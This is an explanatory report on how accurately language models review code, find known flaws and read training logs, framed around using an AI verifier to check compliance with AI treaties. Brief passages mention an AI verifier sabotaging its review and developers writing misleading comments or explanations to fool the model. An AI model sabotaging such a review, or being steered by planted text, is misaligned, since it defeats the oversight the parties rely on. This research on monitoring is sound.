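# How reliably current language models audit large codebases and machine-learning training logs

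## What would a model have to get right to judge compliance from code and logs?

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep its rules. Researchers have proposed agreements to limit how states and companies develop artificial intelligence (AI), for example by capping the computing power that goes into one model or by banning some lines of research. Much of the evidence on whether a developer kept such a rule is in its codebase, the program files it uses to train and run its models, and in its training logs. A training log consists of a training run's settings, error values at each step, timings, lists of data files, saved copies of the model (checkpoints) and hardware readings.

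A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, can read both code and logs, so several proposals would use one as the inspector. This AI verifier would use agreed tools and instructions to read confidential records and return a verdict on whether the developer followed a rule. The inspected party is the state or company that owns the records. The inspecting party is the state or body that relies on the verdict but is not allowed to see them.

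### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose two rival states agree that every training run must leave a log and use no more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A company in one state has just finished a large run, and the other state wants to know whether it followed both rules. Before anyone reads the records, the two sides agree on which model will read them, the exact wording of its instructions, what inputs it may receive and which answers it may give. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) sets out these terms for any task in which a capable model stands in for a trusted third party.

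The company's engineers then load the code and logs into a sealed computer at the company's site. The model works there as an agent, which means it takes many steps, opening files, searching for terms and sometimes running a command, and bases each step on what it has found so far. At the end, the computer gives the inspecting state one word, "true", "false" or "unsure", and none of the code.

The answers are short because each one could leak information. An answer chosen from four options carries at most two bits, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits, as Rowstron (2026) calculates in *Agentic Witnessing* for a prototype of this arrangement.

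Proposals differ on how to seal the computer. *Auditor-in-a-Box*, which describes a working demonstration, uses a trusted execution environment, a region of a processor that the machine's operator cannot inspect and that issues a signed statement of which program is running. Both parties sign a plan listing every step, and the released result can be as small as a single bit. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial chips that much and instead proposes at least three separate machines behind an air gap (no connection to any outside network). Each side trusts one of the machines and a third party trusts another, and a result is released only when all the machines agree.

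Nuclear arms control offers a precedent, which Cankaya also cites. Detector readings from a warhead are themselves sensitive, so engineers built devices that analyse the readings internally and show inspectors only "go" or "no-go". Those devices performed a fixed calculation on a spectrum, whereas a model reading a codebase has a much more open-ended task.

Secrecy is the first reason to take on that difficulty. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that rival states may restrain themselves only if they can check on each other, and that they will resist any check that exposes model weights, algorithms or data to theft. A foreign inspector who reads the training code leaves knowing what it contains. The second reason is that there is too much for people to read. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of computing jobs a day, even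 when it samples sparsely, and wants to eliminate manual inspection wherever possible. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check a ban on AI research and judges automated methods, including code review by AI, the best way to monitor organisations that have declared themselves.

Another way to check compliance secretly is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. But the statement has to be mathematically exact, and the findings an agreement would need often are not. Scher gives the example of finding that a piece of code "implements a novel training algorithm". When a model judges questions of that kind, Shumailov and colleagues concede, correctness depends on the model's capability, and the guarantee is weaker than a proof. Scher lists the model's ability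 to read code and logs as an open difficulty, along with making sure that nobody can manipulate the model and that it does not sabotage the review.

### From files to verdict

To reach its one-word verdict, the AI verifier has to find the code relevant to the rule, work out what that code does, connect it to the logs of the runs in question, and apply the rule to the result. Research on automated compliance checking divides the work similarly. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, 2026) moves from identifying evidence to applying the rule to making the decision. *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (Zhang, Ran and Tang, 2025) describes how human reviewers scan a codebase for suspicious modules, narrow their search to the relevant lines, and then justify the finding by citing an article of the law.

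An error in any of these tasks can make the verdict wrong. Suppose the rule is that every training run must leave a log. The company's main training script may log every run, while a small script in a folder of experiments launches runs without logging them. A model that never opens that folder will answer "true", and the inspecting party has no way to see the gap. A model might also find the right function, `log_run`, but miss that it stops early whenever a debugging setting is on. If it does notice, it still has to check the run settings to learn whether anyone switched debugging on, and for which runs, because neither the code nor the settings alone would reveal the breach. Finally, the model has to decide whether a ten-minute debugging run counts as a "training run" under the agreement.

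Small error rates compound across these four tasks. If each task succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, all four succeed about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). The real figure could be higher, since a careful agent can catch its own earlier mistakes and a wrong step sometimes doesn't change the final answer. It could also be lower, because code that is hard to find is often hard to understand too.

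Showing that the company kept the rule also takes a more thorough search than showing that it broke it, since a single unlogged run is enough to prove a breach. The model has to look everywhere a breach could be, so a lapse in searching tends to produce a false "all clear". Worryingly, search was the weak point when Zhang and colleagues tested six models on Android apps under the data-protection laws of Brazil, Singapore and Canada. The models did better, if unevenly, at naming the legal articles that applied to a given snippet than at locating the relevant code in a whole project. The task is hard partly because many places in an app call the same function in nearly identical ways, and only a particular condition around one call makes it a violation. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the task still involves both locating the code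 and judging it.

How hard all this is depends on the question. Three examples, in rising order of difficulty, give a sense of the range.

Almost all the evidence for whether code logs every run is in the code itself, and the rule needs little interpretation. The hard part is searching completely, which the word "every" requires.

To judge whether a training run stayed under a compute limit, the auditing model needs the code, the logs and some arithmetic. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or fragment of a word in the training text). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under a limit of 10²⁵. But if an early line in the log shows that the run resumed from a checkpoint already trained on 8 trillion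 tokens, the total including that earlier training is 18 trillion tokens and 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the limit. The arithmetic is easy, but the auditing model also has to find that line and determine whether the agreement counts the earlier training.

*Did the developer train this model on a forbidden kind of data?* Scher's example is a rule that limits code to 5% of the training tokens. Someone has to decide whether a forum post with a few lines of code counts, then apply that decision consistently across trillions of tokens. Small mistakes also matter. If 4% of the data is code, and the auditing model recognises all of it but also mislabels 2% of everything else as code, it will measure 5.9% and wrongly report a breach.

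Some early evidence suggests that models struggle to interpret requirements even when the files are small. *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026) tested how well language models could judge whether scripts that automatically build and test software complied with a checklist. The models could detect straightforward problems but could not reliably judge items that were ambiguous or depended on context. They included fairly small open models such as Gemma-3 12B, and the strongest current systems would presumably do better.

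Even more capable models will not be able to answer every question. *Auditor-in-a-Box* distinguishes an "intelligence problem" from an "access problem". If the log names a dataset only as "web mix, version 7" and the records contain no sample of it, neither a person nor a model can tell what kind of data it held. The model should then answer "unsure", because "true" would be a guess.

### Counting the errors

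To measure how often a model gets these things right, researchers need ground truth, the correct answers used to score its output. They get it from flaws that people have already confirmed or by planting violations. They then count the model's flags, which are its unconfirmed reports that something looks wrong. Suppose a model examines 100 files, 10 of which break a rule, and flags 12.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
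|---|---|---|---|
| Files that break the rule | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Innocent files | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| All files | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Recall is the share of real violations that the model finds, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The miss rate is the other 20%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 8 of 12, or 67%, and the false discovery rate is the other 33%. The false positive rate is the share of compliant files that the model flags, here 4 of 90, or 4.4%. The base rate is the share of all files that are violations, here 10 of 100, or 10%.

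The false discovery rate and the false positive rate both count the same four mistakes, but the first divides them by the number of flags and the second by the number of compliant items. If the model had produced the same 12 flags in a collection of 10,000 files, 10 of them violations, its precision would still be 67%, but its false positive rate would be 4 in 9,990, or 0.04%, about a hundred times lower than before. Converting one rate to the other requires knowing how many compliant items the model left unflagged.

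Most studies of language models on code report precision or the false discovery rate, usually together with recall. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), for instance, measures recall on 265 known security flaws and false discovery rates on real projects. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) measures the recall and precision of an audit of one project's documentation, using 47 real errors and 20 planted ones. Precision and the false discovery rate suit software developers, who want to know how much time false alarms will waste. They are also easier to compute than the false positive rate, because someone only has to check the flags. The false positive rate requires a count of innocent items, and in a codebase it isn't obvious whether an item is a line, a function or a file.

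A compliance regime also needs the model's false positive rate. A party that has kept every rule has only innocent items to show, so its risk of a false accusation depends on how often the model flags such items. Precision on a test set full of known flaws doesn't give that rate, and where violations are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most flags wrong. False positives matter even more if a verdict becomes a binding finding, a conclusion of compliance or breach that carries agreed consequences. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the inspecting side treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. *Auditor-in-a-Box* is more tolerant of false alarms, because a wrongly flagged party can submit clearing evidence inside the sealed computer, and would even tune the model to flag too much. The parties would still need the false positive rate to estimate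 how many appeals to expect.

A model can avoid false accusations by answering "unsure" on every difficult case, which makes its error rate look low unless those answers are counted as misses. Any published error rate for an AI verifier should therefore come with the share of cases on which it answered "unsure".

### Authentic records, borrowed evidence

All of these measures rest on the large assumption that the model sees complete, genuine records. Baker and colleagues split verification into checking the computing that a party declares and checking for undeclared computing elsewhere. Within the declared part, they separate confirming that models and outputs were produced as claimed from checking that the declared models, data and code have the required properties. The accuracy of an AI verifier concerns only that last check. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) likewise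 holds that an automated inspector needs information on every aspect of a system that bears on compliance, and some way to attest to information from untrusted sources. If a company trains a second model on hidden chips, even a perfect reading of the first model's logs will not reveal it.

Other researchers work on securing the records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's computing clusters and the outside world to collect raw evidence for later compliance checks. If we assume the records are authentic and complete, we can ask how well a model reads them without first settling whether such systems work. Even then, the code can be needlessly convoluted or contain comments written to mislead the model.

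There is little direct evidence on how well models judge compliance from code and logs, because hardly anyone has tried this kind of audit. Developers do not hand over their training code and logs for experiments. Even authentic technical documents are hard to get, so *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests how well language models assess compliance with the European Union's AI Act, had to use ones written by a language model. The commercial tools that Scher thinks developers could adapt to police an agreement have traditionally been used to find bugs and security flaws.

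Most of the evidence therefore comes from software security and maintenance, where models review changes, look for flaws, compare code with its documentation and trace failures through logs. This work resembles compliance auditing in one important way: a security flaw and a treaty violation can both consist of a few lines in a very large codebase. But security researchers have had decades to agree on what counts as a flaw, and they can often prove one exists by making the program fail. No such test exists for whether a training method is "novel". Most bugs are also accidents, whereas a developer who breaks an agreement on purpose has good reason to make the offending lines look ordinary.

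## How accurately do models review changes to code?

On most software teams, a programmer who wants to alter shared code proposes a change, known as a pull request or a patch. A colleague reads the altered lines (the diff) and comments on anything that looks wrong before the team accepts the change. Reviewing a change is easier in one respect than searching a whole codebase for security flaws, because the diff shows where to look. On a repeat inspection, an AI verifier could likewise read only what the inspected party had changed since the last one.

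### How researchers score a review

To build a benchmark, researchers collect real pull requests from public projects and list the known problems in each, usually from human reviewers' comments. They then show a model the same changes and apply a rule to decide which of its comments match a listed problem. Precision and recall both depend on the list, since a comment counts as correct only if it matches a listed problem.

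Matching a model's comments to a human reviewer's is hard because the two can describe the same flaw in different words. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a library for building chat programs. New code checked the layout of an on-screen keyboard by reading the first item of the first row. A human reviewer pointed out that the code had not yet checked that the rows were lists, so the input `[1]` would crash it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, warned that the code read the item before checking the shape of the input, and listed `[1]` among the inputs that would cause an error. The comments describe the same flaw, but a common measure of shared wording gave the pair 0 out of 100. Most recent benchmarks therefore use another language model to decide whether two comments mean the same thing.

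Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, built one of the larger benchmarks, MCR-Bench, from 2,269 review tasks in five programming languages. They used a model to extract the problems that human reviewers had raised, ran the extraction three times, and discarded any task where the runs disagreed. Two experienced developers then checked each remaining task. The model used as a judge, GPT-5.2-pro, agreed reasonably well with senior developers about which comments matched (0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

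OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 62% precision and 56% recall on this test. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, commented slightly more often and reached 58% precision and 63% recall. The weakest models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Max, found about a third of the problems.

Even the better scores probably overstate how well the models find problems on their own. Every task spans at least two rounds of review, and the model receives the discussion up to the current round. If a human raised a problem in round one and nobody has fixed it by round two, it counts as a correct answer and also appears in the text the model reads. Part of the task is therefore to work out from the discussion which problems are still unresolved. A model auditing code for a breach that a developer had hidden would not have a colleague's comment pointing to it.

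### Correct comments that count as errors

Another benchmark, *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested the same GPT-5.2 on 200 pull requests from 50 popular projects in ten programming languages. Given only the change, its title and its description, the model found 47% of the listed problems, but 7% of its comments matched a problem on the list.

A model's comment can be correct even if it matches none of the human comments in a benchmark. Suppose a change adds a function that calculates the average time per training step as `sum(times) / len(times)`. The only human comment asks for a clearer name than `times`. The model's only comment is that if a run stops before finishing its first step, the list is empty and the function crashes because it divides by zero. Running the function on an empty list would confirm this. But the scorers count the model's comment as a false alarm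 and the naming comment as a miss, so the model gets 0% precision and 0% recall. A model that only asked for a clearer name would get 100% on both.

Human reviewers leave out many problems. To build a fuller list, AACR-Bench ran six models over 200 changes that people had already reviewed and had 80 software engineers check the results. Of the 1,505 problems on the final list, only 391 came from the original human reviews.

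The *Code Review Agent Benchmark* allows a rough estimate of how much an incomplete list can lower precision. It turns human comments on 184 pull requests into 234 small programs, each of which tests whether a problem raised in the comments has been fixed. A reviewing tool comments on the change, a separate coding agent revises the code in response, and the tool gets credit if the revised code passes the test. Four tools passed between 20% (Codex) and 32% (Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent) of the tests, and together they passed 41%.

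Two of the researchers read 92 comments from the four tools, with the full code at hand, and judged 77 of them (84%) useful. Scoring comments only by passed tests would give a much lower figure. Claude Code wrote 1,336 comments and passed about 75 tests, so crediting one comment per passed test and counting the rest as wrong would put its precision at about 6%.

The 84% is generous because "useful" included suggested improvements, and it comes from only six pull requests. AACR-Bench provides a figure between the two from a larger sample. While it was being built, engineers checked 2,145 comments written by models, and 1,114 problems from those comments, about half, made the final list. Some of the rejected comments may have been duplicates rather than mistakes. The share of correct comments from roughly comparable systems could therefore be 6%, 50% or 84%, depending on who judges them and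 how. An inspected party could not use any of these numbers to work out how often an AI verifier would wrongly accuse it.

Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, tries to separate the two kinds of unmatched comment. A judge model labels each comment "confirmed" if a human raised the same issue, "plausible" if it is factually correct but no human made it, and "fabricated" if it misstates what the code does or refers to code the model was never shown. Across eight models, the share of fabricated comments ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 42% for Llama 3.3 70B, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 23%. This share is closer to what an inspected party would want to know. However, the judge was checked on only 30 comments, and its label agreed with an independent reading of the rules 83% of the time.

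Incomplete lists also distort recall, though this error is harder to see. If neither a human nor a model noticed a problem, it isn't on the list, and no model is penalized for missing it. Models supplied about three quarters of the AACR-Bench list, which should make the test easier for models of the same kind. To keep their answers clean, Zheng and colleagues excluded pull requests that were later found to have introduced a bug, but those were the cases in which human reviewers had demonstrably missed something. Benchmarks built this way hardly measure the worst failure an AI verifier could have, which is missing a breach that everyone else also overlooks.

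### Why similar models get such different scores

The list of known problems explains only part of the spread. Benchmarks also differ in how they decide whether a model's finding matches a known problem, and some are stricter than a compliance audit would need. In one pull request, a programmer had limited a text field to 200 characters. The human reviewer wanted a field type with no limit, while Claude Code flagged the same limit but suggested raising or documenting it. The test in the *Code Review Agent Benchmark* required the unlimited type, so Claude Code got no credit. An AI verifier would only need to find the flaw, not propose a particular repair.

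How readily a system comments matters at least as much. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer systems on AACR-Bench. The table gives results for the Anthropic and OpenAI models.

| System | Comments on 200 changes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 5,980 | 7.2% | 28.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,200 | 15.9% | 12.7% |
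| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 266 | 27.8% | 4.9% |
| OpenCodeReview with Claude Opus 4.6 | 889 | 33.9% | 20.0% |
| OpenCodeReview with Claude Opus 4.8 | 465 | 37.8% | 11.7% |
| OpenCodeReview with GPT-5.5 | 728 | 32.1% | 15.5% |

When both ran in Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 found fewer than half as many listed problems as the older Opus 4.6 and wrote a fifth as many comments. Opus 4.8 is more likely to have a higher threshold for commenting than to be worse at reading code, though it is hard to distinguish these explanations with this kind of benchmark. Both Claude models and GPT-5.5 already have stronger successors, whose scores may also differ because of their commenting thresholds.

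OpenCodeReview is the team's own tool, and several of its makers also worked on AACR-Bench, so its lead over the other two deserves some caution. But with the same underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, precision rose sharply from 7% to 34%, while recall fell from 29% to 20%. The tool assigns one agent to each changed file and gives it a small fixed set of search functions. In a second pass, a model sees only the diff and deletes any comment that the diff contradicts. Two states that wanted to certify an AI verifier would therefore have to test the model together with the instructions and tools it was going to use.

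No setting in the table would suit an inspection as it stands. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote about 30 comments per change, far more than anyone could follow up under an agreement that discourages manual checks. Codex wrote between one and two comments per change and missed 95% of the listed problems. Some of the listed problems were trivial, but nothing in the benchmark suggests that Codex missed only trivial ones.

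The remaining source of variation is the model's input. Kumar collected 350 pull requests and tested eight models on 100 of them, with three versions of the input. The leanest had the diff and a short summary. The middle version added surrounding code and notes on how the changed parts behave, and the fullest also included outlines of the project's tests. With the leanest version, the models found 21% to 31% of the issues humans had raised. All eight scored lower overall with the fullest version than with the leanest, although two scored slightly higher with the fullest version than with the middle one.

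The drop was steepest on problems that depend on the code around the change, where extra context should help most. On these problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall score fell from 0.22 to 0.10 (out of 1) when it could see that code. Kumar attributes this to the additional text drawing the model's attention away from the changed lines.

This result would be worrying for an AI verifier, which has to connect code with settings and logs, but it may not carry over to one. Even the fullest input was only about 2,500 tokens, a few pages of text that a script had selected in advance, and most of the eight models were old or small by 2026 standards. An agent chooses which files to read and can go back for more. AACR-Bench has mixed evidence on agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5's precision rose from 9% to 40% when it worked as an agent instead of reading the change alone, but its recall fell from 43% to 10%.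 GPT-5.2 gained little precision as an agent, and its recall fell from 47% to 3%. As agents, four of the five models found problems that depended on other files more often than problems visible in the diff, but the rates were so low (3% to 14%) that we can conclude little from the difference.

### What the models get wrong

Code review scores also count many problems that a treaty would not cover. About 65% of the problems in MCR-Bench concern readability, documentation, tests or code organisation, and fewer than 1% concern security or privacy. GPT-5.2 did a little better on more serious problems, finding 58% of logic errors and 65% of missing checks, compared with 49% of trivial problems. This is mildly encouraging, because a function that skips its logging step is more like a logic error than a badly named variable.

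Zheng and colleagues also had four programmers sort the mistakes by cause. Among the false alarms, 33% concerned problems the developers had already fixed, 28% were suggestions or speculation presented as defects, and 22% came from ignorance of a project's conventions. An AI verifier reading a company's private training code would often encounter unfamiliar conventions, and the company could not rely on an outsider to know which were harmless.

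Among the misses, 23% involved effects on other files. In another 15%, the model assumed that a partial fix had solved the whole problem. In 6.5%, it trusted a developer's claim without checking it against the code. That share is small, but these were ordinary open-source projects, whose developers had little reason to deceive anyone. A company trying to hide a violation could write explanations meant to reassure a reviewer, and the benchmark does not measure how often they would work.

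### An AI reviewer for the Linux kernel

A test with a few hundred code changes and a fixed list of answers can only approximate real use. The Linux kernel offers a much larger trial. In March 2026, Google engineer Roman Gushchin announced Sashiko, a system that uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to review every patch sent to the kernel's main mailing list.

Kernel developers label a bug fix with a "Fixes:" tag that names the change that introduced the bug. These tags identify faulty changes regardless of what reviewers said at the time. Gushchin (2026) reports in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* that Sashiko found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs identified this way. Human reviewers had missed all 1,000. A couple of months earlier, before better models and instructions, Sashiko's share was in the low 30s. Gushchin thinks it can't reach 100% because nobody could spot some of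 these bugs by reading the code.

This recall figure comes from a developer's measurement of his own system. It is still in one way the most relevant one available, because it is based on real faults that people had missed, but it excludes faults that nobody has found yet.

Gushchin had no comparable number for false alarms, which he called much harder to measure. He asked for a vetted set of flawless changes to test the system on. The share of those changes that it wrongly flagged would be its false positive rate. Lorenzo Stoakes (2026), who maintains part of the kernel's memory-management code, doubted that perfect changes exist in the kernel, "certainly not mine". He also found Sashiko noisier than an earlier set of review instructions running on Claude, but useful enough that he was going to fix bugs it had reported in his own work.

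The available figures for Sashiko, which reviews patches, are estimates. A news article, *Sashiko*, quotes the system's developers as putting false positives "well within 20 percent range", based on limited manual checks, with most of those in a grey zone. Andrew Morton, who wanted to make patch authors respond to Sashiko's comments, cited a hit rate of about 60%. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) reports Stoakes's objection that this was the rate per review and that the rate per comment was worse.

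The share of reviews that identify a real bug can be much higher than the share of comments that are correct. Suppose Sashiko writes 100 reviews with three comments each, and 60 of the reviews identify a real bug. If each of those 60 has one correct comment and two wrong ones, 60 of the 300 comments are correct, or 20%. If every comment in those 60 reviews is correct, the share is 60%. Morton's figure is compatible with anything from 20% to 60%.

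By May the disagreement had widened. In the thread *Stop false review statements* (2026), the maintainer Krzysztof Kozlowski estimated that 80–90% of Sashiko's output was false positives. Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, replied that 80–90% of the reports he had seen were true. Neither had counted the reports. They maintain different parts of the kernel, and Gushchin had said in March that the instructions covered some parts much better than others, so both could be roughly right about their own area. If so, an average error rate would be a poor guide to any particular inspection, and a model that did well on one company's code might do badly on another's.

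They may also have meant different things by "false". A developer who posts as pbonzini on the Linux news site LWN gives an example in *Everyone insane or what?* (2026): one Sashiko report on his patches described a failure correctly, but the failure could not happen in the code as it then stood. He thought such a report could still show that the code needed an explanatory comment. Another reader replied that every mistaken report costs the same effort to investigate and dismiss, however clever it is. That reader also recalled a rule of thumb from the makers of Coverity, an older bug-finding tool: they aimed to keep wrong reports below 20%, and considered anything above 30% definitely bad. (Kernel developers call this the false positive rate. Strictly, it is the false discovery rate.)

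Whether to fix a failure that cannot yet happen is a matter of preference for a patch author. But under an agreement that requires training runs to be logged, it would matter a great deal whether code that *could* launch an unlogged run, but has never been called, counts as a violation. The parties would have to write the answer into the rules beforehand, because a better model could not settle it.

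The May argument started over a "Reviewed-by" tag that Sashiko had attached to a patch. In kernel development, the tag records a reviewer's opinion that a change is appropriate and free of serious known problems. Kozlowski insisted that only a person could give one. Laurent Pinchart, another participant, said that he would not take a model's tag to mean that a patch was ready to merge. Roeck trusted Sashiko's feedback "significantly more than human reviews", but said that neither kind of review guaranteed that a patch was free of bugs.

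## How many known flaws do models find in a whole codebase?

On a first inspection, an AI verifier has no earlier version to compare with, so it has to search everything the inspected party has written. To test this, researchers give a model a whole project as it stood before a known flaw was fixed, and check whether the model's warnings include that flaw.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, one of the most thorough tests of this kind, compared eleven tools on 265 known flaws of eight types in C, C++ and Java projects. Two were general coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five were specialised detectors, which use a language model for certain steps of a fixed procedure. The other four were traditional analysers, which check code against hand-written rules. The researchers also ran the tools on recent versions of 24 open-source projects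 or parts of projects, the largest with 6 million lines. Nobody has a list of the flaws in that code, so they could only measure how many of the warnings were wrong.

Overall, the two agents found far more of the known flaws than the other tools did.

| Flaw | Known cases | Codex found | Claude Code found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory never released (C/C++) | 50 | 34 | 40 |
| Memory used after its release (C/C++) | 25 | 10 | 9 |
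| Use of an empty pointer (C/C++) | 35 | 22 | 16 |
| File or connection never closed (Java) | 50 | 39 | 45 |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder (Java) | 49 | 37 | 44 |
| Web page runs an attacker's script (Java) | 28 | 14 | 18 |
| Program runs an attacker's code (Java) | 17 | 7 | 15 |
| Program runs an attacker's system command (Java) | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| All | 265 | 165 | 192 |

In C and C++ the agents averaged 60% recall and 32% precision. In Java, Codex found 64% of the flaws and Claude Code found 82%, but Claude Code raised about twice as many warnings (382 to 192). As in code review, the precision figures may be too low because the list of real flaws is incomplete.

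The recall figures may be too high. All these flaws were public, so the models could have seen the fixes in training, although the researchers read the agents' sessions and found no explicit sign of it. The prompt also named the type of flaw to look for, which matters less here because an AI verifier would get the same help from the wording of the rule.

Most of the specialised detectors did badly, and a stronger model barely raised their recall. RepoAudit, which follows paths through a program from predefined starting points, found 2 of the 110 C and C++ flaws with GPT-5.4, while Codex found 66 with the same model. The researchers think the detectors' rigid procedures kept the model from using its full abilities. CodeQL, a widely used traditional analyser, found 15 flaws and issued more than 1,100 warnings.

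### False warnings on current code

On the 24 current projects, the agents reported far fewer flaws than most of the other tools, but some agents were wrong much more often than others.

| | Wrong warnings, C/C++ | Wrong warnings, Java |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2 of 22 (9%) | 7 of 22 (32%) |
| Claude Code | 40 of 54 (74%) | 63 of 77 (82%) |

These are false discovery rates. Codex's 9% comes from two mistakes in 22 warnings, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 29%. The rate also doesn't measure how many flaws Codex missed. It raised 44 warnings in roughly 25 million lines of code, and the number of flaws it missed there is unknown.

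To get these numbers, the researchers had Codex judge which warnings were correct, including its own, because checking thousands by hand would have taken too long. A model that overlooks a safeguard when it raises a warning could easily overlook it again when judging that warning.

The researchers then checked 621 of the labels by hand and found 94% of them accurate. For each tool and project, they sampled up to five warnings that Codex had called correct and up to five that it had called wrong. Codex never had more than five of either kind in one project, so the check should have covered all 44 of its warnings. This makes it less troubling that Codex marked its own warnings. Still, the 94% is an average over all the tools, and two more errors among Codex's C and C++ warnings would double its rate there from 9% to 18%.

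Codex also seems to have done more checking before reporting a flaw. It made about 32 tool calls (searches, file reads and other commands) per warning, while Claude Code made about 21. Extra checking can prevent false alarms like one from Claude Code, which reported a memory leak in a function called `create_cache` without checking the code that calls it. `create_cache` could fail and return without releasing memory it had set aside, but its caller then runs a clean-up routine that releases the memory.

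An AI verifier could make the same mistake about logging. A training script might contain no logging code because the program that launches it records every run. A verifier that read only the script would wrongly report that the company had broken the logging rule.

### A flaw that the agents' searches never reached

One of the memory leaks that both agents missed is in a file of more than 17,000 lines. A function there calls `nlmsg_new` to allocate memory for a message. A few lines later, if a certain condition holds, the function returns without freeing that memory, so the program loses a little memory each time.

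The flaw is easy to see once someone looks at those lines, but to find them, an agent must first learn that `nlmsg_new` allocates memory. Both agents opened the file and ran text searches for functions that might do so. Neither identified `nlmsg_new`, which is specific to this project and has a name quite unlike `malloc`, the standard C function for allocating memory, so they never checked whether the code released the message. The researchers suspect that the file's size and complexity were the cause.

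Codex missed 44 of the C and C++ flaws and Claude Code missed 45. The researchers attribute 40 of each agent's misses to one of two failures. The agent either did not recognise a relevant function, or recognised it but did not examine where the code misused it.

Outright misreading was rarer. In ImageMagick, an image-processing program, one function sets memory aside at line 2770, can return early at line 2785, and releases the memory at line 2831. Claude Code classified the function as safe based on the release at the end, but the early return skips that step.

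To test how much of the problem was missing knowledge, the researchers then gave the tools a list of each project's own functions for setting aside and releasing memory, and changed nothing else. Recall on the 50 memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% for Codex and from 80% to 96% for Claude Code.

This is probably the study's most useful result for an auditor. If a company supplied an accurate list of every function that starts a training run, loads data or writes to the log, a current agent might find nearly all the code that matters. But the researchers made sure their list was accurate, whereas an auditor would be relying on a list written by the company under inspection. An incomplete list could be worse than none, because the model might not search beyond it.

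As a precaution, an ordinary program could list every function in the codebase, which takes no judgement, and the model could then go through all of them. IRIS, one of the specialised detectors, works roughly this way. The researchers found that it covered a project's functions more completely than a rival that guessed from a few examples. IRIS also labelled many harmless functions as dangerous, so the precaution would probably cause some false alarms.

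Knowing what to look for helps less when a flaw runs through many parts of a program. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the code and the published description of each flaw. The agents had to name both the place where an attacker's input enters and the line where it does damage, to within five lines. Of 31 flaws whose path had at least nine steps, the best of nine combinations of model and agent software located 7 (23%). All the models were open-weight (anyone can download them), and the leading closed models would presumably do better. The task resembles tracing a forbidden dataset from a settings file, through several loading functions, to the run that used it.

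### How much of the code does an agent read?

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, the flaws that the agents missed tended to be in larger files than the flaws they found, in both C/C++ and Java. Two specialised detectors that work from a compact map of a program's possible paths, instead of reading whole files, did not show this pattern.

On the 24 current projects, Codex took 15 minutes and cost $5.38 per project on average, while Claude Code took 13 minutes and cost $9.67. The most expensive run by either agent cost about $45. Some specialised detectors were far slower or more expensive. RepoAudit, using an older Claude model, cost $1,248 for one project, and another detector ran for more than three days. All these costs would be small for a state verifying a treaty.

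Codex cannot have audited these codebases thoroughly. It took in at most 6 million tokens on any project, but the largest project has 6 million lines, or roughly 60 million tokens at about ten tokens per line. Codex can therefore have read at most about a tenth of that project, and less if it reread anything. The projects averaged about a million lines, and Codex made an average of only 59 tool calls on each.

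Reading selectively is a sensible way to find some flaws quickly, but it is a poor basis for answering "true" when asked whether *every* training run leaves a log.

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and listed 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. When they gave coding agents an open-ended request to audit a whole project, the agents reported a handful of findings and identified less than 1% of the listed bugs.

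The researchers then divided each project's files into groups, from 5 to 90 per project, and gave each group to a fresh agent session. The agent could still open the rest of the code, and it received a description of the project and an outline of which functions call which. Recall rose roughly tenfold. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest recall, 20.8%, at a cost of $1,185 for all 20 projects, or about $100 per 100,000 lines. Raising a model's reasoning setting also helped. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's recall rose from 5% at its lowest setting to 17% at its highest, and its cost rose from $8 to $131.

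The recall of 21% is much lower than the 60% to 80% above, but the tasks were different. The agents in *PROBE* had to report bugs of every kind, with no hint about which kind mattered, and the list of known bugs contains only those that maintainers happened to fix. Most of the agents' findings were not on the list, but a panel of models judged 84% of these to be real bugs. In a human check, the verdicts matched the panel's on 93% of the findings that both could decide.

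The tenfold gain matters more for an inspection than the 21% does. The two parties could agree in advance that the AI verifier will assign every file to a session and record each assignment. That would stop the model from leaving whole folders unopened, though it would not guarantee that the model understands each file.

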